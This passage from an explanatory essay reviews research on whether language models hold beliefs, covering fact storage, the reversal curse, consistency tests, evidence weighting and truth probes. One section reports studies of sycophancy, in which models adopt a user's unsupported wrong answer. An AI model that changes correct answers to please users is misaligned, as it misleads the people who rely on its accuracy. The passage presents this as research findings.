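The weak effects count against the idea that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons, but they would be expected if it is spread over many. A pattern of expression can also carry information about the world, because people write "Ouagadougou" after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" largely because it is the capital. Niu and colleagues call a pattern "knowledge" only if it also holds when the question uses a synonym or reverses the sentence. By that standard, the model must be able to use the pattern in more ways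 than it appeared in the training text. Experiments on models trained from scratch can test this, because the researchers know exactly what text the models were trained on.

### Training on invented people

A commercial model's answer to a question about Burkina Faso might come from an atlas in its training data, or from a quiz book that contained the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta.

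The researchers trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all these people. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half. Unfamiliarity with the form of the questions could not explain a failure, because the models had already been trained on such questions about 50,000 other people.

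In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order. After training, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the new questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

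Varying the text made a great difference, although the facts stayed the same:

| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One version, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the order shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by testing when a fact can first be read from the model's activations. They trained probes to identify a person's employer at several points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single version of each biography, a probe could identify the employer only 2 per cent of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details together rather than to the name alone, roughly as if it had learned that someone born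 on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at that university works for Meta. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled versions, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

The model trained on one version can recite what it learned but can hardly use it in any other way. It has parametric memory by Zhang and colleagues' definition, since what it learned persists and shapes its output. But if a belief must be available for inference and action, the model remembers Anya's employer without having a belief about it. A representationalist would find it hard to argue that the model has the belief but can't access it, because the model doesn't connect the employer with Anya.

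Real training text describes a capital city in many different ways, so a large model probably links "Ouagadougou" directly to "Burkina Faso". Obscure facts are more at risk of being stored in a form the model cannot use to answer questions. In the experiments, including varied biographies of some people reduced this problem by also improving answers about people who had only one biography. Still, a developer who wants a model to learn something new would clearly do better to rewrite a document in different ways than to repeat it thousands of times. An auditor cannot conclude from a wrong answer that the fact is absent, because a model that fails every question about Anya may still complete her biography word for word.

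### How much a model can hold

Researchers can also use the biographies to measure how much factual information a model can store. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each invented person's birth date had 67,200 equally likely values, so storing it takes about 16 bits.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later paper in the series, estimates that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge for each weight, or parameter. At that rate, one invented birth date would take up about eight weights. A model with seven billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The limit stayed about the same when the researchers reduced the precision of each weight to eight bits.

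Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight for models of the GPT family, but they measure something different. They define unintended memorisation as the information a model has about a particular dataset, beyond what it has learned about how such data arise. A model that has learned to add can predict the end of "212 + 305 = 517" without having seen that line, so its success doesn't count as memorisation. To exclude general learning completely, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no rules to learn. As the amount of data grew, the models memorised more until they reached a limit.

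A random sequence contains no claims, so a model that has memorised one has nothing to take as true. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore closer to a measure of storage space than of knowledge. The two-bit estimate counts only information about facts such as where people were born, but the model also has to learn how sentences express those facts. That might explain why the estimate is lower, though the experiments also differed in their data and methods, so this extra learning needn't account for the whole 1.6-bit difference.

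*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a rough range of two to four bits per weight. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. Such figures limit how much a model can have stored, but they don't show whether it believes what it has stored, since a person can memorise a railway timetable without believing it is still accurate.

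### Learning a fact in one direction

Someone who learns that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso can normally also say which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often couldn't reverse facts in this way. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they tested this with invented celebrities. The training text always gave the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. After further training on such sentences, a model was given a description and asked for the name. If it had only seen that name before the description, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

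The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People state such facts in the first order much more often than in the second. When a prompt included the fact, models could easily reverse it, so they understood what the reversed question meant.

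The way models recall facts plausibly explains why they can learn a fact in one direction without learning the reverse. A country's name activates associations, and attention extracts the capital from them. Training a model to predict "Ouagadougou" after "Burkina Faso" tends to strengthen the link from the country to the capital, but nothing in that sentence trains the model to activate "Burkina Faso" when it reads "Ouagadougou".

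In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reported that even models trained on trillions of tokens show the reversal curse, where a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". This happens because a small number of names and facts account for much of what people write, so a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. They proposed training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

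As of 2026, the reversal curse looks more like a limitation of one way of training models than a sign that they can't understand relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data to separate the effect of word order from that of the relation's meaning, and attributed the failures mainly to word order. When the training data included facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. The paper also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, are less affected.

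Researchers have also become more careful about which reversals they expect models to make. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always preserve its meaning. "Ouagadougou is a city" doesn't imply that every city is Ouagadougou. A fair test uses the inverse relation, such as turning "is the capital of" into "has as its capital".

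These controlled experiments do not measure how often the largest assistants of 2026 still fail to reverse real facts. Web search can also hide the problem, because the assistant then only needs to reverse a fact that is already in its context. The weakness still matters when teaching a model a new fact. If a country moves its capital, the training documents should include some sentences that start with the country and others that start with the city.

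A reversal failure is weaker evidence against belief than it may seem. People can also find it easier to recall something, such as the alphabet, in the order they learned it. A student of French may know that "hérisson" means "hedgehog" but be unable to think of the French word for a hedgehog. She still believes that the two words mean the same thing, as she shows by agreeing at once when she hears it. If a model rejected the reversed statement, that would be stronger evidence against belief than a failure to complete it.

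### Inferring what training never stated

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states. They further trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, without any of those distances in its context, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. These inferences were unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated patterns.

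Surprisingly, a model can identify an unnamed city from scattered distances but fail to recall a fact when the order of the sentence is reversed. This may be because training is more likely to produce an unstated conclusion when that conclusion makes the training text easier to predict. Treating the unnamed city as Paris helps the model predict all the distances, but learning to answer "Daphne Barrington" when asked who directed a film doesn't help it predict sentences in which her name comes first.

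This result is the strongest evidence among these experiments that a model's weights can contain more than patterns of expression. No training document stated that the numbered city was Paris, so the model couldn't have learned to repeat it. The result is also relevant to Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion that predicting text well may require a model to track what is true. But the model's conclusion depended on the distances in the documents. If the researchers had made up distances that fit Rome, the same training would presumably have led the model to identify the city as Rome. A person's beliefs depend on evidence in the same way, so this dependence doesn't count against the view that the model has beliefs. However, the result doesn't show that the model did more than find the most useful way to predict those documents.

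### Storage before and after post-training

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's internal states can become beliefs when post-training gives them the function of helping the model answer truthfully. If this involved changing the stored facts, comparing the same model before and after post-training might reveal the change.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are a simplified version of that comparison. They trained models on questions and answers, as one common kind of post-training does, although the models were tiny and nobody rated their replies. When the biographies varied in wording and order, training on questions about half the people let the model recall facts about the other half, whom the questions never mentioned. The model had evidently already linked those facts to the right names and only had to learn how to answer. When each biography came in a single version, the same training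 achieved very little. Mixing the questions with the biographies from the start gave much better results, with 86.6 per cent of answers correct. Training on questions can therefore affect how a model stores facts, but it may come too late if the model has already learned them badly.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and post-trained versions of larger models. They report that post-training didn't change where the models stored facts, though it adapted some of their representations of those facts and added new ones. They also found that the direction in activation space separating true statements from false ones was very similar in the base and post-trained models. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations could influence how it judged statements. The direction associated with refusing a request, however,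 differed between the two models.

This evidence suggests that post-training mostly changes what a model does with facts it has already stored, which fits poorly with the idea that post-training converts those facts from one kind of state into another. If the base model already represents the distinction between true and false statements, then training on prediction alone was enough to produce that distinction, or something that closely resembles it. However, a direction in the model's activations that separates true from false statements might track what people commonly say rather than whether the statements are true.

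Hofweber and colleagues can accept all this, because on their view a stored fact can become a belief without changing physically. But then its becoming a belief can't explain why the model later answers more truthfully. Changes in how the model uses the fact after post-training would have to explain that. It is also uncertain how far these findings extend to the most capable current models, which undergo far more post-training.

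### Stored facts and stored fictions

Experiments on storage can show in what form a model stores a fact, which parts of the network it needs to recall the fact, and which questions elicit it. This is useful even to someone who doesn't care about belief. If a model links an employer to a list of personal details but not to a name, an auditor should use those details in her questions instead of the name. If it links a country to its capital but not the reverse, she should ask in both directions.

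The same experiments can't show whether a model is committed to what it stores. All 100,000 people in the biographies, including Anya Briar Forger, were invented, but the models had no way to detect this because the text wasn't labeled as fiction. If Allen-Zhu and Li had started every biography with a notice that it came from a novel, a model could still have linked Anya's name to her employer, and a probe could still have read off the employer from her name. Similarly, a reader can remember that Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street without believing that he existed.

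How a model stores a link also doesn't show whether the link should be judged by its truth. A feed-forward layer applies the same formula to the accurate link between Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou as to an inaccurate one between Anya and Meta. To find out whether a model takes either link to be true, researchers have to test whether it relies on the link in new tasks, and whether it stops doing so when it learns that the link is false.

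## Behavioural tests of whether models act on what they store

Researchers can test from a model's behaviour alone whether it takes Ouagadougou to be the capital of Burkina Faso. They can reword the question, give the model decisions that depend on the answer, and show it evidence for a different city.

### One question in several wordings

The simplest test is to ask a model the same factual question in several wordings and see whether its answers agree. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that pre-trained models often answered paraphrased factual questions inconsistently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test on 13 mostly newer models.

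A paraphrase that slightly changes the question would make a consistent model look inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write the paraphrases, threw out any that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning was the same. People who compared about 1,250 of the pairs judged that 92 to 98 per cent matched in meaning, depending on the set of questions. The researchers also removed randomness from the models' choice of tokens, so any difference between two answers came from the wording.

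Suppose a model gets the capital of Burkina Faso right in four out of five wordings of the question, an average accuracy of 80 per cent. Faghih and colleagues also count the question towards a rough upper limit on what the model knows, because it was right at least once. They don't count it towards what the model knows reliably, because it wasn't right every time.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent of the originally worded questions correctly. Its accuracy was 38.4 per cent when each question was scored by its most common grade across all wordings. Accuracy hardly changed because rewording gained about as many correct answers as it lost, but the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied with the wording for 29.7 per cent of the questions. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model on these questions, and more recent models may be more consistent.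 Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and reasoning at length before answering also improved consistency.

A model can also be consistent because it rarely answers. Llama 3.1 8B's grades varied on only 4.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, but it declined to answer about 95 per cent of them. Some inconsistency also doesn't show in the grades, since a model that answered "Bamako" to one wording and "Niamey" to another would be marked "incorrect" both times.

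Faghih and colleagues suggest that when a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, it has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such failures similarly. This is plausible for a capital city, which a model is unlikely to guess. But some of the correct answers may still be guesses. If a model chose at random between the right city and one other for each wording, it would be right at least once in five wordings 97 per cent of the time.

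Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so paraphrasing mainly made it decline fewer questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong answers, which is better evidence that it had stored facts it was failing to retrieve.

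How consistently a model uses a stored fact is only weak evidence of whether it believes that fact. Experiments on knowledge neglect suggest that people also fail to use what they know, so inconsistency doesn't rule out belief. Rote learning could also produce consistent answers, since a pupil who recites the capitals could memorise a separate response for each wording of the question.

### Predicting decisions from one number

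A more demanding test checks whether a model's statements fit its decisions. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder designed one for *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model has a belief about something uncertain, a single number representing its degree of belief should explain its answers to many different questions.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. For chronic kidney disease, the model read a patient's details, such as age, weight for height and history of high blood pressure, and judged whether the patient had the disease. For Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, it read a game's transcript and judged whether a particular player was one. For social science, it read an experiment's materials and judged which of two conditions had the higher average result.

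Each case came with 16 prompts. The model had to give a probability in one, choose among five levels of likelihood in two, and make a decision in the other 13, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another was a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. The third was a decision in which missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone trying to get the best average result should say yes to all three if the probability is above 20 per cent and no to all three if it is below.

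Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. The probability that the language model reports scatters around *z*, and the chance that it says yes to a decision prompt rises with *z*:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b ln(z / (1 − z))

Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case. Together they set a tipping point, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and *b* determines how sharply the answer changes around it. Suppose the tipping point is 0.20, and a model's other answers about a patient imply a *z* of 0.30. If *b* is 1, the chance of a yes is 63 per cent. If *b* is 10, it is over 99 per cent, and the model's answers are almost exactly what a fixed rule applied to a single estimate would give.

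The researchers tested the statistical model on cases they hadn't used to build it. They estimated *z* from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable of the nine language models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

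For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate for a domain or type of decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the statistical model, so the single number reflected more than a habit specific to one topic, such as kidneys. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented another way, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

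Asking directly for a probability worked nearly as well as using the full set of prompts. In the best models, that one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a strong model directly is therefore mostly enough to find out how it judges such a case, provided it has no reason to mislead.

However, these results concern judgements about a case the model had just read, not facts it recalled from its weights. The model presumably drew on stored knowledge, for instance that kidney disease is more common in older people, but the experiment did not test any single stored fact. Every prompt included the details of the case, so the model did not have to keep its judgement from one prompt to the next and may have had only a disposition to form the same judgement each time. The model was also instructed to write out its reasoning before answering.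 A strong model could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold, and then its decisions would match its reports because it had made much the same report before each decision.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The weights and the case were the same throughout, so there is some reason to attribute the belief to the session rather than to the weights, at least for judgements that take working out. But answers from one session helped to predict those from another, as one would expect if the sessions shared stored knowledge.

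Researchers could adapt the design to test a stored fact. Without putting the answer in the prompt, they could ask the model to name the capital of Burkina Faso, estimate the probability that it is Bobo-Dioulasso, decide whether to accept bets on that at various odds, and say where to send a letter to one of the country's ministries. If one number predicted all the answers, the model would be using the fact as well as reciting it.

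### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can give the same probability and differ greatly in how easily they would change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. (This sense of "weight" has nothing to do with the weights of a network, for which "parameters" is the clearer word here.)

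They use a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. Someone who starts out treating every possible chance as equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should give heads on the next toss the probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one head in two tosses, *p* is 2/4, or 0.5. After twenty heads in forty tosses, it is 21/42, which is also 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first probability rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Asking for a probability before that toss would not have revealed the difference.

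Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave a model either a record of 64 tosses in order or a summary of how many had been heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses, with a quarter or three quarters of them heads, and measured how strongly the model's new estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (*a*) and on the new proportion (*S*). The weight of the old evidence is

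w = 16 × a / S

For an ideal reasoner, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. The record and the summary give her the same evidence, since the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

The models gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 observations when the tosses were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. In the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as 9 observations when the question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

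The researchers also selected records and summaries that led a model to almost the same estimate. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models tested this way. In four of them, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In the fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Someone who shortened a model's notes into a summary might therefore leave its present answer unchanged but make that answer easier or harder for new evidence to change, without knowing which.

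The problem nearly disappeared when models reasoned in writing first. Three of them wrote out the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The 64 tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 observations, whether given as a summary or as a record. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, so they couldn't tell whether the weight came from the answer itself or from computation before it.

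Li and colleagues propose that models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how much weight to give it by rereading the text. They tested this by "steering" models, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the activations, so that a model predicted the next toss as if it had seen a different record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased most of the effect of steering but left over 40 per cent of the effect of an actual record. A neutral passage of about the same length, about a town library, left the effect of steering in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the effect of steering survived new evidence about as well as the effect of an actual record, so the proposal may not hold for every kind of network.

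The coin experiments also concern beliefs that the researchers set in the context. When a model recalls a fact from its parameters, it has no source text to reread. A pupil who learned the speed of sound from her teacher may remember that she did, and so have some idea how much contrary evidence should change her mind. It is unclear what in a model would serve this purpose. As future work, Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples and another directly on a probability, so that both make the same prediction, and then testing whether contrary evidence changes their predictions equally.

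### When the context contradicts a stored fact

Other researchers have tested how firmly models hold stored facts by putting a contradictory claim in the context, such as a document that names Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso. Models do not consistently favour either the stored fact or the context. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), before the researchers altered any activations, answers followed the context 82 per cent of the time on one set of conflicts and 27 per cent on another.

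The effect of a contradictory passage depends on the task and on how plausible the passage is. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when a task required them to follow a passage against their stored knowledge. Contradictory passages also lowered performance when the task required only stored knowledge. Implausible passages lowered performance less than plausible ones.

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) paired 3,462 facts with false alternatives and wrote prompts that expressed each alternative in 19 ways. For each of 16 models, they used only facts that the model got right without the false claim. They then asked, for example, whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model counted as following the context only if it said no to Paris and yes to London.

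Averaged across the models, attributing the claim to an authority made it more persuasive, while reporting it as somebody's belief or saying only that it might be true made it less persuasive. A sensible listener would react the same way. But the claim also became more persuasive with changes that gave no evidence that it was true: phrasing it as a command, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", or using a formal tone or the tone of an adult talking to a small child.

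Sentences that began by asking the model to suppose the claim were also among the more effective. Someone who has agreed to suppose that London is the capital of France may say yes when asked whether it is, without believing it. So at least some of the models' answers may show cooperation rather than a change of belief.

Larger models from the Llama and Gemma families followed false claims less often than smaller ones, and Du and colleagues speculate that this is because their stored knowledge is stronger. Post-training also generally made models follow false claims less often. But the post-trained Qwen 3 models followed the context at a high rate whatever their size, and the version with 8 billion parameters did so 18 per cent more than its pre-trained counterpart. So whether a model keeps to a stored fact depends partly on who trained it and how, as well as on the fact.

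### Whether the source's reliability matters as it should

A model shouldn't always keep to what it has stored, because countries move their capitals and training text contains mistakes. Suppose it gives Ouagadougou a probability of 0.99 of being the capital of Burkina Faso, and a source that is right nine times in ten names Bobo-Dioulasso. If those are the only two possibilities, the odds on Ouagadougou should fall from 99:1 to 11:1, or a probability of about 0.92. If the source is right 999 times in a thousand, the odds should fall to about 1:10, and the model should change its answer.

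Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether reliability has this sort of effect on four recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim for a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own opinion. They also adopted it more often the better the source's stated record of accuracy was. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source.

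Models defer more to credible sources than to users, as they should, but they often defer too much or too little. Shapira and colleagues also tested models on questions they had initially got wrong, this time adding a claim in favour of the correct answer. Across both kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's unsupported answer 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 98 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Instructions meant to stop a model from deferring to the user also made it less likely to accept answers from better sources.

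A model might repeat a user's mistake only to please the user. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models that their score depended only on factual correctness. In one condition, the models were told that the user would see the answer, and in the other, that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This suggests that the models treated the claim as information about the question, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says.

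A small change of wording can indicate how good a source is. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a premise and asked how likely a conclusion was, before and after a further piece of information. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but this is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new information moved the models' estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of 15 set-ups, it moved them 2 to 9 points less when the prompt introduced it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Distrust of the speaker would explain these smaller movements, but not why hearsay also made an estimate more likely to move the wrong way in several set-ups.

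The models in these experiments had also stored information relevant to the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolated the effect of the source by using conflicting descriptions of invented people, places and organisations, about which no model could have stored anything. Most of the 13 models tested preferred claims from government agencies and newspapers to claims from private individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Repetition also makes claims seem truer to people, so this weakness alone doesn't distinguish models from things that have beliefs.

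Schuster and colleagues then asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' answers favoured the same source as their behaviour had, usually more strongly, but in 38 they favoured the other one.

Models also have an easier task when the prompt states a source's reliability than when they must judge it themselves. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources barely better than chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. An assistant that searches the web usually has to judge reliability itself. If a popular page named the wrong capital, the assistant might repeat the error despite having the right answer in its weights.

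### Which marks of belief these tests reach

Behavioural tests give the most direct evidence on one of the four marks of belief, use in inference and action, because the researcher can see what the model decides. They can also test whether the model responds to evidence, although a single result is hard to interpret. A model that maintains that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, whatever it is told, may be committed to the claim or merely insensitive to evidence. If it drops the claim on a stranger's word, it may never have been committed to it. Comparing its responses to strong and weak sources helps to distinguish these possibilities.

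Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of commitment. Steady answers and resistance to bad evidence both suggest commitment, but a model writing the lines of a stubborn diplomat in a story could show both while defending a falsehood. Telling the model that only accuracy matters makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model may also call its earlier answer a mistake when a user corrects it, which suggests that it treats truth as the standard of correctness, but it could have learned to do this from text in which people admit mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues' argument depends on what the model's internal states are for, which no behavioural test can establish.

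A superficialist such as Schwitzgebel would give these results great importance. He could say that the strongest models come close to having beliefs* (the behavioural kind) about cases they have just read. A fact that GPT-4.1 gives in some wordings but not others would be an in-between case. He would also have reason to doubt that a model has a stable belief* about a capital if a stranger's unsupported remark can change its answer. Before saying much about stored facts in general, he would want a test like Smolin and Wilder's without the case in the prompt.

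A representationalist would treat the same results as clues to what is inside the network. The number *z* belongs to Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, and its success in predicting answers doesn't show that the network contains that quantity, just as the chess program's early queen moves didn't show that it contained a rule about them. The coin experiments give further reason for doubt, because a record and a summary of the same tosses should have had the same weight if the model had formed one representation of the coin's bias, together with how firmly to hold it. The network might still represent the answer and work out the weight only when new evidence arrives. The representationalist would have to examine its activations to find out.

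## Probing experiments that look for belief inside the network

### Training a probe for truth

To find out whether a network represents Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, researchers can train a probe like the ones that recovered the positions on the Othello board. A probe for truth reads the activations the network produces while processing a statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which researchers treat as the probability that the statement is true.

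They start by collecting statements that they know to be true or false and labelling them accordingly. They run each statement through the model and usually record the activations at its last token, because attention passes information only forwards and earlier positions can't reflect the whole statement. A linear probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector of activations, w is another vector of the same length, and b is a single number. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

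Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and training produced w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The statements below come from a real data set, but the activations are made up.

| Statement | Label | Activations h | w · h | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya. | True | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Scandium has the atomic number of 21. | True | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Alan Turing invented the power loom. | False | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
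| Rome is the name of a country. | False | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |

The vector w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and p rises as h moves in that direction. Researchers call the direction a "truth direction" if it separates true statements from false ones. Because each vector contains thousands of numbers, a probe can easily fit a pattern that holds only for its training statements, so researchers test it on new statements, preferably about another topic.

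In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann report that Azaria and Mitchell gathered 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear formula. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell applied it to five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, it classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. It scored highest on statements about capital cities, which overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

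### Searching for consistency without labels

A probe trained on labels can learn only from questions people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that didn't need labels. They hoped that even a model that repeats people's mistakes might represent the truth internally, and that they could recognise this representation by its logical consistency.

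Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, begins by answering each question both ways. One text says that the answer to "Is Ouagadougou the capital of Burkina Faso?" is yes, and the other says that it is no. The probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

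confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss penalizes a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. One that gave 0 to everything would have no confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1. A probe that gave 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" would do much better, with a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to behave this way.

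A probe could bring both losses to zero by tracking only the last word, giving 1 to every text ending in "yes" and 0 to every text ending in "no". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after this step still may not be knowledge.

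Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of those sets. The probe answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

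The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA apparently still carried information about the right answers even as it gave more wrong ones. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so those results provided little evidence either way.

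### Failures on negated statements

Someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun will reject the statement that it doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes show the same consistency by negating statements from two of Azaria and Mitchell's topics. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The ranges below cover three late layers of LLaMA 30b.

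| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the researchers trained the probes on the original versions of the negated test statements and on negated statements from the other topic. Even then, the probes did little better than chance. Their scores below 50 per cent without this training suggest that they often responded to the claim inside the sentence regardless of the "not".

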